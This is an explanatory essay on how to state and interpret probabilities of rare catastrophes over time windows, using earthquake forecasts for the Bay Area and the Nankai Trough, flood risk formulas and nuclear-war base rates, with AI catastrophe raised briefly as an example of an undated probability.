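# Stating the probability of rare catastrophes without predicting when they will happen

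## What it means to give a probability without a date

People who study rare disasters can often estimate how likely one is over a given period without knowing when it will happen. Seismologists do this for earthquakes and engineers do it for floods. More recently, AI researchers have done it for a possible catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Some less careful estimates don't specify a period at all.

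In September 2026 the US Geological Survey (USGS) estimated a 74% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or above would strike the San Francisco Bay Area within the next 30 years. The Hayward–Rodgers Creek fault system, which runs beneath the crowded cities of the East Bay, has the highest chance of any in the region, at 34.3%, according to ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

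USGS's figure of 34.3% means there is about a one in three chance of at least one large earthquake on the fault in the next 30 years, and about a two in three chance of none. USGS is not predicting an earthquake 30 years from now or in any other particular year. "It could go another hundred years, it could be tomorrow," the seismologist Lucy Jones told ABC News. Neither outcome would show that USGS's estimate was wrong.

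*Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (Aagaard, Blair and colleagues, 2016) gives the previous estimate as a 72% chance of "at least one" earthquake "somewhere" in the region. A resident of Santa Rosa cannot read this as the chance of heavy damage at home, since the earthquake might strike at the other end of the bay. The 72% also includes the chance of two or three large earthquakes.

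### Predictions and forecasts

In 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila in central Italy, and the Italian government asked an international commission what warning science could offer. The commission's report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), defined a prediction as a deterministic statement that an earthquake will or will not occur in a particular region, time window and magnitude range. A forecast gives a probability, greater than zero and less than one, that such an earthquake will occur.

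The USGS says that an earthquake prediction must give a date and time, a location and a magnitude, and that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. Several decades ago in China, small earthquakes and odd animal behaviour prompted a warning, and many people slept outdoors and survived the earthquake that followed. The USGS counts this as a forecast rather than a prediction, and adds that the next large Chinese earthquake had no precursors and killed thousands. The Conversation says, more cautiously, that nobody has predicted an earthquake in a way that others could repeat.

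Sources define "forecast" differently. USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* uses "forecast" for short-range figures, usually for aftershocks, and "probabilities" for long-range ones. The textbook chapter *Memories of the Future* uses "prediction" for hours, days or weeks and "forecast" for months or years. According to USGS's *Earthquake Risk Communication Design Storm*, some seismologists object even to "operational earthquake forecasting", the usual name for rapidly updated short-term probabilities, because they think it implies more ability to predict than anyone has.

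The commission's definition seems better, because the length of the time window does not change the kind of claim being made. After the L'Aquila earthquake, Italian seismologists produced aftershock forecasts for 24 hours at a time, and these were still probabilities. Someone who says that a magnitude 6.7 earthquake *will* hit the Bay Area before 2043 is making a prediction, even if the deadline is years away.

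### Three kinds of statement

A *dated prediction* is a claim that an event will happen at or by a stated time. In a famous example, Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, concluded from his work on how rock fails in mines that an earthquake of magnitude greater than 9 would strike off the coast of Peru. He gave June 28, 1981 as the preferred date. In January 1981, a panel of American experts rejected his reasoning. *Memories of the Future* describes how a USGS official made sure to be in Lima on the predicted day to reassure people. The earthquake did not happen, and by the next morning anyone could see that Brady had been wrong.

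That exposure is the main strength of a dated prediction, and many amateur predictors avoid it by staying vague. USGS gives two examples: a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States in the next 30 days, and a magnitude 2 on the west coast today. Both will come true because earthquakes of these sizes are so common. *Earthquake Prediction*, from the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network (PNSN), points out that even a more specific prediction can come true by luck, so scientists cannot flatly deny one in advance.

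A *probability over a window* is the chance that an event happens at least once within a stated period, without saying when in that period. A single outcome refutes such a statement less decisively than it refutes a predicted date. In 1984 seismologists gave a 95% chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault, between 1987 and 1993. It came in 2004. *Memories of the Future* calls the forecast "sort of, but not exactly, a failure", which is about right, because outcomes with a 5% chance do occur, but a miss at 95% is decent evidence that something was wrong with the model. The Hayward–Rodgers Creek figure of 34.3% is even harder to refute, since neither an earthquake nor 30 years without one would be very surprising. To find out whether events that seismologists rate at one in three happen about a third of the time, someone would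 have to check many such forecasts together.

An *undated probability* is stated without a time period, as in "there is a 20% chance that AI ends in catastrophe". Listeners have to supply the period themselves, and one may assume "in the next decade" while another assumes "ever". The statement also sets no date after which the absence of a catastrophe would count against the speaker.

The chance that an active fault *ever* produces a large earthquake is close to 100%, whether it ruptures every century or every ten thousand years, so the undated figure carries almost no information. An undated probability well below 100% makes sense only for something that may never happen. Someone who gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, and means "ever", is therefore also giving an 80% chance that the danger never materialises or that people get past it for good. This is a substantial claim about the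 long-run future that speakers rarely spell out.

Careful institutions sometimes leave out the time period too. USGS describes typical earthquake probabilities as ranging from "1-in-30 to 1-in-300" without naming the period. Readers have to infer from the context that it is probably a single year.

### The parts of a complete statement

The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network (PNSN) asks that a scientific prediction state where, when, how big and how probable the event is, and why the scientist expects it. Adapted to disasters in general, this standard requires a forecaster to state the probability along with the event and its threshold, the time window, the assumed conditions, and the basis for the figure.

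Changing the threshold for what counts as the event can change the probability more than any scientific dispute does. For the same region and period in which seismologists gave a 72% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more, they gave 98% for magnitude 6.0, as CBS News' *Major Quake Threat Looms Over Hayward Fault* reports. For the Los Angeles area, USGS gives a 30-year chance of 60% at magnitude 6.7, 46% at magnitude 7 and 31% at magnitude 7.5. The chance falls because earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each whole step of magnitude. "The chance of a big earthquake in Los Angeles" could therefore be any of these three figures, depending on what the speaker counts as big. The word "catastrophe" is at least as open to interpretation when applied to AI.

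The window needs a start date as well as a length. *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake* (Quarnstrom, 2026) recounts that USGS raised its decade-old Bay Area estimate from 72% to 74.1% after the *San Francisco Chronicle* asked for an update. But the 72% was for a window that closes in 2043, while the 74.1% is for the 30 years from now to the mid-2050s. More than a third of the old window has already passed without a large earthquake. If the new risk is spread evenly over its 30 years, the chance of a large earthquake in the rest of the old window is only a little over half. So the headline "odds increasing" is correct for a 30-year window that moves forward with the calendar, but the odds have fallen for the window USGS originally announced.

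Readers can also mistake a conditional probability for an unconditional one. The Conversation reports that New Zealand's Alpine Fault has a 75% chance of rupturing in the next 50 years, and that there is "an approximately 80% chance that this earthquake will be a magnitude 8 ...". The 80% applies only if the fault ruptures. The chance that it ruptures in the next 50 years and the earthquake reaches magnitude 8 is 0.75 × 0.80, or about 60%. Someone who takes 80% as the chance of such an earthquake in that period overstates the danger by a third. Forecasters also make assumptions that headlines leave out, such as that the average rate of past earthquakes will continue.

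USGS bases most of its long-term probabilities on the average rate of past earthquakes. Where a fault has no usable history, its scientists estimate how fast the two sides slide past each other, calculate how many years it would take to store up enough slip for an earthquake of a given size, and convert that into a yearly rate. The second method requires more assumptions, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which method USGS used.

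### Whether it will happen and when

Two uncertainties sit inside any probability with a window. Write *q* for the chance that the event ever happens, and *F(t)* for the chance that it happens by time *t*, supposing that it happens at some point. Then

P(event by time *t*) = *q* × *F(t)*

For a large earthquake on an active fault, *q* is practically 1 and all the uncertainty is in *F*. The geology essay *Earthquake prediction is a fool's errand* says that predicting the San Andreas Fault will rupture within the next 250 years is safe but useless, because the rupture could come tomorrow or two centuries from now. Geologists can often work out a fault's average interval between large earthquakes, but individual intervals differ from it by a century or more, so the essay rejects the word "overdue".

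An asteroid that might hit Earth is the reverse case. Astronomers can calculate its orbit well enough to name the day it would hit, as they did with the asteroid 2024 YR4 and December 22, 2032, while still being unsure whether it will hit. Here *F* jumps from 0 to 1 on a single date, and all the uncertainty is in *q*.

An AI catastrophe may never happen, and if it does, nobody knows when. A single figure such as "10% by 2100" combines these two uncertainties. One person might give this figure because they think that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe ever happening and that it would certainly come before 2100 if it came at all. Another might think the chance of it ever happening is 50%, with a fifth of that falling before 2100. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the first person would think the danger had passed, while the second would still see about a 44% chance of one (the remaining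 40 percentage points divided by the 90% chance of getting that far). They would presumably want quite different policies.

### Frequency, belief and ignorance

If a die is rolled many times, the share of sixes settles near one in six. The frequency view of probability defines "a probability of one in six" as this long-run share. But the next 30 years in the Bay Area will happen only once. *Earthquake prediction is a fool's errand* addresses this with a thought experiment: if one could run the next 50 years multiple times, how often would a big earthquake occur? This picture is helpful, but the reruns take place only in a model, so the frequency is only as good as the model.

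The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark made this objection in *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2012). They criticized an earlier estimate, from USGS's *Calculating the Earthquake Odds*, of a 70% chance (plus or minus 10 points) of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Bay Area before 2030. Scientists had based that figure on geological maps, rules of thumb, expert opinion, physical models and computer simulations. Freedman and Stark concluded that no standard interpretation of probability fits such a mixture, and that both the 70% and its margin of error are poorly supported.

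The main alternative is to treat a probability as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. One-off events then pose no special problem, but two people can give different numbers from the same evidence without either having miscounted. Theorists have traditionally measured belief by the bets a person would accept. This works reasonably well for an earthquake but not for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

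Most probabilities given for natural disasters combine observed frequencies with judgement. An earthquake estimate, for example, may use both the rate of past earthquakes and the weight a panel gives to rival theories. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so any probability for one expresses a belief, though evidence may still make one belief more reasonable than another.

Uncertainty can also be divided into chance variation and lack of knowledge, which statisticians call aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. The uneven gaps between ruptures on a fault look like chance variation, and may remain even if seismologists learn everything they hope to learn. Other uncertainty comes from not knowing which theory is right. In 2002 a new group of experts lowered the Bay Area figure to 62%, for the period before 2032. Three more years of strain on the faults can hardly explain a drop from 70%,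 so the change must have come mostly from what the experts thought they knew. The 62% was an average, and USGS explained that the theories under consideration gave anything from 37% to 87%.

If a bent coin has landed heads 62% of the time in a million tosses, another thousand tosses will barely change the estimate. But one good argument about which theory was right could have moved the Bay Area's 62% earthquake estimate to 37% or 87%, even with no change in the ground.

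## Turning a yearly rate into a chance over decades

Engineers call a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year a "100-year flood", because floods that large come once a century on average. Someone who takes out a 30-year mortgage on a house beside a river needs to know the chance of at least one such flood before the loan ends.

The simplest way to get it is to start with the chance of *no* flood. The house has a 99% chance of staying dry in the first year. If one year's weather has no bearing on the next, the chance of two dry years is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and each further year multiplies the result by 0.99 again. With *p* for the yearly chance and *n* for the number of years,

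P(at least one event in *n* years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Over 30 years, the chance of no flood falls to 74%, so the chance of at least one is 26%. Over 100 years, the chance of at least one flood rises to 63%.

A hundred yearly chances of 1% add up to 100%, which means an average of one flood per century, not a 100% chance of a flood in any given century. About 37% of centuries would have no such flood, another 37% would have exactly one, and 26% would have two or more. The extra floods in that last group offset the centuries with none, so the average is still one.

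Disasters can also strike at any moment, so it helps to have a version that doesn't depend on calendar years. Let λ be the average number of events per year, and cut a period of *t* years into *m* short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λ*t*/*m* of containing an event, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − λ*t*/*m*)^*m*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λ*t*), and therefore

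P(at least one event in *t* years) = 1 − exp(−λ*t*)

This is the Poisson formula, which applies to events that arrive independently at a constant average rate. For the 100-year flood it gives the same 26% and 63%. The rate and the yearly chance are nearly equal when events are rare but differ noticeably when events are common. For example, a river that overflows once a year on average (λ = 1) has a 63% chance of overflowing at least once in a given year.

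Multiplying the rate by the number of years is a decent shortcut when the answer is below about 10%. For a yearly rate of 1% over five years, multiplying gives 5% and the formula gives 4.9%. Over 30 years, multiplying gives 30%, which is four points too high.

### From a window back to a yearly rate

Running the formula backwards turns a published probability into a rate:

λ = −ln(1 − P) / *t*

USGS gives a 74% chance of a large Bay Area earthquake in the next 30 years. The formula converts this to a rate of 0.045 a year, or one such earthquake every 22 years on average. Simply dividing 74% by 30 gives only 2.5% a year, or one every 41 years. The rate from the formula can also be used to calculate the chance over other periods. For the next ten years it is 36%, well above the 25% found by dividing 74% by three. These calculations assume that the rate stays the same throughout the 30 years.

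Several sources of danger combine in the same way, by multiplying the chances that nothing happens. The Hayward–Rodgers Creek fault system has a 34.3% chance of a large earthquake, so its chance of none is 65.7%. The chance of no large earthquake anywhere in the Bay Area is about 26%. If the faults behave independently, the chance of none on all the other faults must be about 40%, since 0.657 × 0.40 is about 0.26. Those other faults together therefore have about a 60% chance of at least one large earthquake.

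### When the chance depends on the last event

If the yearly rate is constant, a town has a 1% chance of a 100-year flood this year whether its last one was 99 years ago or last spring. A constant rate is a sensible assumption for rivers, because the risk doesn't build up between floods. But many seismologists doubt that it is right for faults. The plates on either side of a fault keep moving, and strain builds up where they stick together until a large earthquake releases it. In this view, another large earthquake is unlikely soon after the last one and becomes more likely as the years pass.

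Japan's Earthquake Research Committee, the government panel that publishes long-term earthquake probabilities for the country's faults and ocean trenches, normally uses models of this second kind. It uses the Poisson formula instead when, for example, the date of a fault's last earthquake is unknown, according to its annual update, *長期評価による地震発生確率値の更新について* (2026).

The calculation needs a distribution of gaps between earthquakes. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that a gap lasts *x* years or less, and suppose that *s* years have passed since the last earthquake. The chance of another within the next *t* years is

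P(event in next *t* years, given *s* quiet years) = [*F*(*s* + *t*) − *F*(*s*)] / [1 − *F*(*s*)]

The numerator is the chance that a gap ends inside the window. The denominator is the chance that it lasts at least *s* years. Dividing by it excludes shorter gaps, which are no longer possible because *s* years have already passed without an event. If the rate is constant, *s* cancels out and the formula reduces to the Poisson formula.

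The committee uses the Brownian Passage Time (BPT) distribution for *F*. This distribution assumes that strain builds at a steady average rate with random variation, causes an earthquake when it reaches a limit, and then returns to its starting level and builds again. Its two parameters are the average time between earthquakes and how much the individual times vary around that average.

The Nankai Trough, a plate boundary off Japan's Pacific coast, makes a good worked example. One of the committee's calculations has an average gap of 117 years between great earthquakes, with a typical variation of a fifth of that. In January 2025, by the committee's count, 79 years had passed since the last one. With those values *F*(79) is about 0.03 and *F*(109) is about 0.39, so the chance over the next 30 years is (0.39 − 0.03) / 0.97, or 37%. A constant rate with the same average gap gives 23%. The two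 diverge much further at other points in the cycle:

| Years since the last great earthquake | 30-year chance, constant rate | 30-year chance, BPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | practically 0% |
| 40 | 23% | under 1% |
| 79 | 23% | 37% |
| 117 | 23% | 77% |

The hazard rate is the chance per year that the event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. It stays flat in the constant-rate model but rises for most of the cycle in the BPT model, so the published probability goes up even if nobody learns anything new. In January 2026 the committee raised the chance of a great earthquake off Nemuro, in Hokkaido, from about 80% to about 90%, according to Jiji Press' *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (2026). Before rounding, the committee's figure had risen only from 84% to 85%, because another year had passed without the earthquake.

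### Guessing the contents of an urn

It is often hard to establish whether the chance rises with time. Stein and Stein (2013), in *Shallow Versus Deep Uncertainties in Natural Hazard Assessments*, explain the difficulty with an urn that holds 20 balls marked E for "event" and 380 marked N for "no event". Somebody draws one ball a year, so the chance of an event in the first year is 1 in 20.

Under one rule, the person puts the ball back every time, so the chance stays at 5% and an event is never "overdue". Under another rule, the person adds one E ball after each year without an event and removes 20 after each event. Twenty quiet years would then raise the chance from 5% to 9.5%, and an event would bring it back down. Stein and Stein also try removing only 10 E balls after an event. Additions then tend to exceed removals, so the chance drifts upwards over the long run.

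Anyone who knows the rule and the starting numbers can work out the chance exactly. But a seismologist is like someone who has seen only the past draws and must infer both the rule and the contents of the urn. When Stein and Stein plot the events from the three versions, they are very hard to tell apart. Models with memory also have more parameters to estimate from the same short record.

They call uncertainty *shallow* when the probabilities are reasonably well known, so that past events are a good guide to future ones, and *deep* when the right model or its parameters are poorly known. They think the best way to test the models is to see how well each one predicts what happens next, but this would take too long for faults that rupture every century or two.

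Parkfield, where earthquakes came about every 22 years, offered a faster test, but the result is open to argument. The failed forecast gave a 95% chance of an earthquake within a seven-year window, using a model in which the chance depends on the time since the last earthquake. Stein and Stein say the miss could be an unlikely outcome under a sound model, or a sign that Parkfield's earthquakes occur at a constant rate. A constant rate of one every 22 years would have given only about a 27% chance for the same window, so a miss would have been unremarkable. The miss therefore favours the constant rate, though a single miss is too little evidence to decide between the two models.

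At Nankai, by contrast, great earthquakes have been fairly regular. The five gaps between them since 1361 range from about 90 to about 150 years. With a constant rate and the same average, fewer than one gap in five would fall in that range, and five in a row would be very unlikely. This comparison is slightly biased against a constant rate, because the range comes from the same data. The 1605 earthquake may also have been of a different type, and leaving it out creates a gap of about 210 years. Still, the chance of a great earthquake at Nankai seems to rise with time since the last one, and the recent dispute has been about how fast it rises.

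### The harbour at Murotsu

The Nankai Trough runs for about 700 km, from Suruga Bay to the sea off Kyushu. Japan's government estimates that the next great earthquake there could kill 298,000 people in the worst case, so its probability gets a great deal of attention.

In 2013 the Earthquake Research Committee put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 to 9 within 30 years at 60–70%. The estimate relied on measurements from one small harbour, Murotsu, near the tip of Cape Muroto on the island of Shikoku. Great earthquakes push the harbour up, and it sinks slowly in the years between them. The committee used an uplift of 1.8 m for the earthquake of 1707, 1.2 m for 1854 and 1.15 m for 1946. The next great earthquake came 147 years after the 1.8 m uplift, and about 90 years after the 1.2 m uplift.

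In 1980 Shimazaki and Nakata proposed the time-predictable model, in which the wait for the next earthquake is proportional to the size of the last one. A big slip releases a lot of strain, and the plates need longer to build it up again. The Murotsu figures give a rate of about 13 mm of uplift per year of waiting, so 1.15 m of uplift corresponds to 88 years. The committee took 88.2 years as the average gap, which put the next earthquake around 2034, and used the BPT distribution to spread the probability around that date.

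The committee also ran the calculation without the harbour data, using only the dates of past earthquakes, and got 10–30%. In 2013 it had no scientific grounds for preferring either method, according to *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), an overview from its parent body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. The committee kept the harbour figure in its main text because it had used that method in 2001, and it put the lower range in the explanatory notes. From then on it updated only the harbour figure each January.

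By January 2025 that figure had reached "about 80%", up from "70–80%". The change made headlines, but AFP's *Japan megaquake' probability up to 82%* (2025) gives the unrounded range as 75–82%, against 74–81% the year before. A rise of about one point had been enough to change the rounded figure, as also happened at Nemuro a year later. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *長期評価の地震発生確率値について* (2025) told the public that the danger had not suddenly increased.

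Hashimoto, Ozawa and Kano (2024), in *Examination of Uplift at the Murotsu Port Based on Documents*, re-examined the papers of the Kubono family, who looked after the harbour for the local lord. The estimate of 1.8 m of uplift in 1707 came from comparing water depths. The harbour was on average 1.55 m shallower in 1759 than before the earthquake, and Shimazaki and Nakata had added 25 cm to account for half a century of sinking.

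The papers don't record how anyone measured the depths, or the exact day or spot. A note beside the numbers says that the writer copied them from another man's notebook, which is now lost. Labourers worked on the harbour almost every year from 1685 to 1871, and the work probably included dredging. Two kinds of measuring rod were in use, one of which would have overstated lengths by 26%. A separate chronicle puts the uplift at 2.1 to 2.4 m. Hashimoto and colleagues concluded that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4 m. Nakata and Shimazaki have since studied the documents themselves and defended the original number.

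An error of this size would shift the predicted date by decades. If we use only the wait after 1707, an uplift of 2.4 m would put the next earthquake in about 2016, which has already passed, while an uplift of 1.4 m would put it in about 2067.

### Two answers for the same earthquake

On 26 September 2025, the committee responded with *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について*, a partial revision of its long-term evaluation. It replaced the single uplift values with ranges, so the value for 1707 became 1.83 ± 0.51 m. The old method had also combined incompatible assumptions, since earthquakes can differ in size in the time-predictable model but each releases the same amount of strain in the BPT model. The committee changed the model so that strain builds unevenly and earthquakes vary in size. It then ran 100,000 calculations to see how much the result could vary given the uncertainties in the data and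 parameters.

This harbour model gave a 30-year chance of "60–90% or higher". The committee printed a second estimate beside it, 20–50%, from an interval model that uses only the dates of the six great earthquakes since 1361. The committee uses the same method for other ocean trenches, where no uplift records exist. The lower figure had previously been left out of the main text, and outside experts and members of parliament had asked why.

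Both are 70% credible ranges, so even if the model is right, there is a 30% chance that the true value lies outside a given range. Under its rounding rule, the committee writes any value of 94.5% or more as "90% or higher", so Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) gave the range as 60% to "94.5 pct or higher".

The old 80% and both new ranges describe the chance as of the same day, 1 January 2025. The Nation's *Japan updates probability of Nankai Trough megaquake to as high as 90%* (2025) reported that officials stressed the revision did not mean the risk had risen. *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), adds that no new ground movement or other finding pointed to a higher or lower danger.

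The committee said that current science could not rank the two models, and the limited data help explain why. Murotsu has three recorded uplifts but only two completed waits, because the wait that began in 1946 has not ended. Two points roughly on a line are weak evidence that uplift determines the wait, especially when one of them could be off by half a metre. The interval model uses five waits but does not account for the sizes of the earthquakes, which differ. If the wait does depend on the size of the last earthquake, the interval model leaves out the most useful evidence. Otherwise, the extra confidence in the harbour model's forecast comes from a coincidence.

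As JST points out, merging the ranges into "20–90%" would be a mistake, because each range holds only if its own model is right. A single figure would need a weight for each model. With the committee's published average values, the conditional formula gives about 77% for the harbour model and 37% for the interval model, so someone who considered the models equally credible would get 57%. USGS's 2002 figure for the Bay Area was a weighted average of this kind, but the Japanese committee declined to choose weights.

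The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion advised authorities to tell residents first that Nankai is in the top danger rank, which starts at a 26% chance over 30 years. If authorities need to give a number, it advised them to emphasise the higher range, on the principle of "act when in doubt". It also noted that the higher range includes the old 80% figure, so plans based on that figure remained valid.

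This is a judgement about the consequences of being wrong, and it seems a good one for a household deciding whether to bolt its bookcases to the wall. It's less helpful to a government dividing money between regions, because the figures for other trenches come from the interval method and aren't skewed upward in the same way. The committee also says that both models put Nankai in the top rank, but the bottom of the 20–50% range is below the 26% threshold for that rank.

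### Changes in 2026

The Earthquake Research Committee recalculated all its probabilities as of 1 January 2026, and neither 30-year range changed. The only changes for Nankai were in the interval model's estimates for shorter periods. The ten-year range went from 0.07–9% to 0.2–10%, and the bottom of the 20-year range rose by one percentage point.

| Window from 1 January 2026 | Harbour model | Interval model |
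|---|---|---|
| 10 years | almost 0–40% | 0.2–10% |
| 20 years | 20–80% | 7–30% |
| 30 years | 60–90% or higher | 20–50% |
| 40 years | 80–90% or higher | 40–70% |
| 50 years | about 90% or higher | 60–90% |

The two models' probabilities get closer as the window gets longer, because under both models a great earthquake eventually happens. The choice between them therefore matters much more to someone planning for 2036 than to someone designing a building to last until 2076.

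In March 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office raised its estimates of the chance of a great earthquake in the week after a Nankai alert, having included more past earthquakes in its count. Sing Tao Headline's *日本地震｜日政府上调南海海槽地震机率 发布警告下爆8级以上地震机会升至10%* (2026) reports that the chance rose from about 0.4% to 1% for the lower level of alert, and from about 7% to 10% for the higher. The Cabinet Office described 1% as ten times the normal weekly chance of about 0.1%.

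That baseline comes from spreading the old 80% evenly over the 1,565 weeks in 30 years. If the interval model's 37% is closer to the truth, a normal week has a chance of about 0.03%, and a week with a 1% chance is more than thirty times as dangerous as usual.

Then in July the South China Morning Post's *Japan's deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (2026) reported a new seabed study, which found that the trough's "locked zone", which scientists had thought was firmly stuck, is far more fluid. This could eventually affect the models, which depend on how strain builds up, but it hasn't yet changed the official figures. *Damage Projections for Nankai Trough and Greater Tokyo Earthquakes*, an overview for Japan's Disaster Preparedness Day on 1 September 2026, still gives both ranges from the year before.

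### Rates that drift

A rate can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the last event. If a warming climate makes heavy rain more common, a river's flood risk rises year after year, and a flood doesn't reset it. The yearly formula then needs a separate chance for each year:

P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

When the rate changes over time, the total of the rates over the period replaces λ*t* in the Poisson version. Suppose the yearly chance of flooding at a certain house starts at 1% and climbs steadily to 2% over 30 years. The average rate is 1.5%, the total is 0.45, and the chance of at least one flood is 36%, compared with 26% if the rate stayed at 1%. A forecaster who expects the yearly risk from AI to rise and then fall could use the same formula.

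The term "100-year flood" becomes ambiguous when the yearly chance of flooding changes. If floods have become more frequent, it could mean either the water level that used to have a 1% chance of being exceeded each year or the higher level that has a 1% chance today. A flood wall built to the old level now has more than a 1% chance of being overtopped each year, even if it is still described as protecting against a 100-year flood.

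Stein and Stein count floods and hurricanes as shallow uncertainty over short periods. Forecasters treat them as happening at a constant rate, so a longer record gives a better estimate of that rate. Over long periods, Stein and Stein expect deep uncertainty, because climate models can't reliably predict how rainfall and storms will change in a given place. Eighty years of river levels still contain more floods than twenty years do, but the early floods happened in a different climate, so including them can make the estimate worse.

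When the yearly rate of floods is uncertain, a long run of years without one lowers the estimate of that rate, even if the river has not changed. Suppose the yearly rate is either 1% or 3%, with an even chance of each. The 30-year chance of a flood is the average of 26% and 60%, or about 43%. If 30 years then pass without a flood, the 3% rate becomes less likely, because it would probably have produced one by now. Its probability falls from 50% to 35%, and the best estimate of the yearly rate drops from 2% to 1.7%. If the climate has been warming in the meantime, the true rate may even have risen while the estimate fell.

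For decisions under deep uncertainty, Stein and Stein recommend looking for policies that work reasonably well across a wide range of possible rates. After Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in 2012, the city's options included doing nothing, installing doors to keep water out of vulnerable tunnels, and building barriers to keep storm surges out of the rivers. The doors might well be worth their cost whether the chance of such a flood is 1% or 3% a year, while the barriers might be worth theirs only at 3%.

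## Estimating the chance of an event with few or no precedents

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so forecasters cannot calculate a rate from the average gap between nuclear wars, as they can for great earthquakes at Nankai. But decades without a nuclear war are still evidence against higher rates, just as decades without a flood are.

### What a clean record rules out

At least two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war had been 10% in each of the 77 years since then. The chance of getting through all of them without one would have been 0.9^77, or about 1 in 3,300, so a rate that high is very hard to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance of a clean record falls to 5%. With *p* for the yearly chance and *n* for the number of years without an event, that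 happens when

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is about −ln(0.05)/*n*. Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It works well when *n* is above 30. For nuclear war, the rule gives an upper limit of 3.9% a year.

At the upper limit of 3.9% a year, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 30 years would be 70%, so the record is compatible with a 30-year chance anywhere from practically zero to 70%. The rule assumes that the yearly chance has stayed the same, although it was surely higher in 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, than in 1995.

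Statisticians attach "95% confidence" to the limit, meaning that if the true rate were 3.9% or more, 77 quiet years in a row would occur no more than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3.9%. A probability for next year also depends on how plausible each rate seemed before looking at the record. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, which gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* quiet years, or about 1.3% here. Someone who initially thought low rates more likely would get a smaller number from the same record.

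A short record rules out very little. Chatbots based on large language models have been in wide use for about four years, and four years without a catastrophe can't exclude even a 50% yearly chance of one. If the danger comes from systems much more capable than today's, the record doesn't include the relevant systems.

A long record can mislead too, if the event would have killed everyone who might have recorded it. Physicists once defended particle accelerators by noting that cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any machine can reach, without destroying them. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that this argument overlooked the fact that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

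If a thousand inhabited planets each have a 1% chance of being destroyed every year, about 450 will be left after 80 years. Historians on those planets will have the same record of survival as historians on perfectly safe ones, so they can't tell from the record which kind of planet they live on. To get round this problem, Tegmark and Bostrom used a model of when planets formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on ones that formed early. They concluded that the risk from particle accelerators was below 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) a year.

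The problem is much smaller for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. People could easily have been alive after such a war, so the fact that there hasn't been one is evidence about how likely it is.

### Choosing what to count

A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency someone uses to estimate a new one. The record of nuclear war gives different answers depending on the class:

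| Cases counted | Nuclear wars among them | Estimate from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Years since the first nuclear weapons (1945) | 1 | about 1.2% a year |
| Years since two rivals had them (1949) | 0 | at most 3.9% a year |
| Crises since 1949 that might have led to nuclear use, if there were five | 0 | at most 45% per crisis |

Converting the last figure into a yearly rate would require a forecast of how often such crises will occur.

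The one positive case probably does not belong in any of these classes. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and (Sort Of) Love Nuclear Forecasting*, James Acton (2023) points out that before Hiroshima, Japan did not know what a nuclear weapon was and Washington had made no nuclear threat, so Japan could not have given way to one. Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, adds that very few later crises could plausibly have ended in nuclear use. He used to compare forecasting from so few cases with forecasting today's US presidential elections from only the four held before the voting system changed in 1804.

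The war in Ukraine persuaded Acton that forecasting is worthwhile, though he still thinks it is just as hard. US officials were already limiting their support for Ukraine because they feared nuclear escalation, so they must have been making assumptions about how likely it was. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, on how serious it would be if the chance "went from 5 to 15 per cent". Acton would rather officials stated such assumptions and debated them. Someone who sees a 0.01% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons to keep Crimea can reasonably help Ukraine try to retake it, while someone who sees a 10% chance can reasonably hold back.

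But he remains doubtful about estimating the chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia over the next 50 years. Before the invasion he thought the main danger was NATO joining the war directly, and a year later he thought it was a Ukrainian attack on Crimea. If the most likely cause can change that much in a year, an estimate for 50 years has to account for many causes that nobody has thought of.

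Even people who lived through the same crisis disagreed about how likely war was. According to Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one half, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. Brookings argues that nothing can settle such a disagreement, and that even teams of skilled forecasters need a good base rate to start from.

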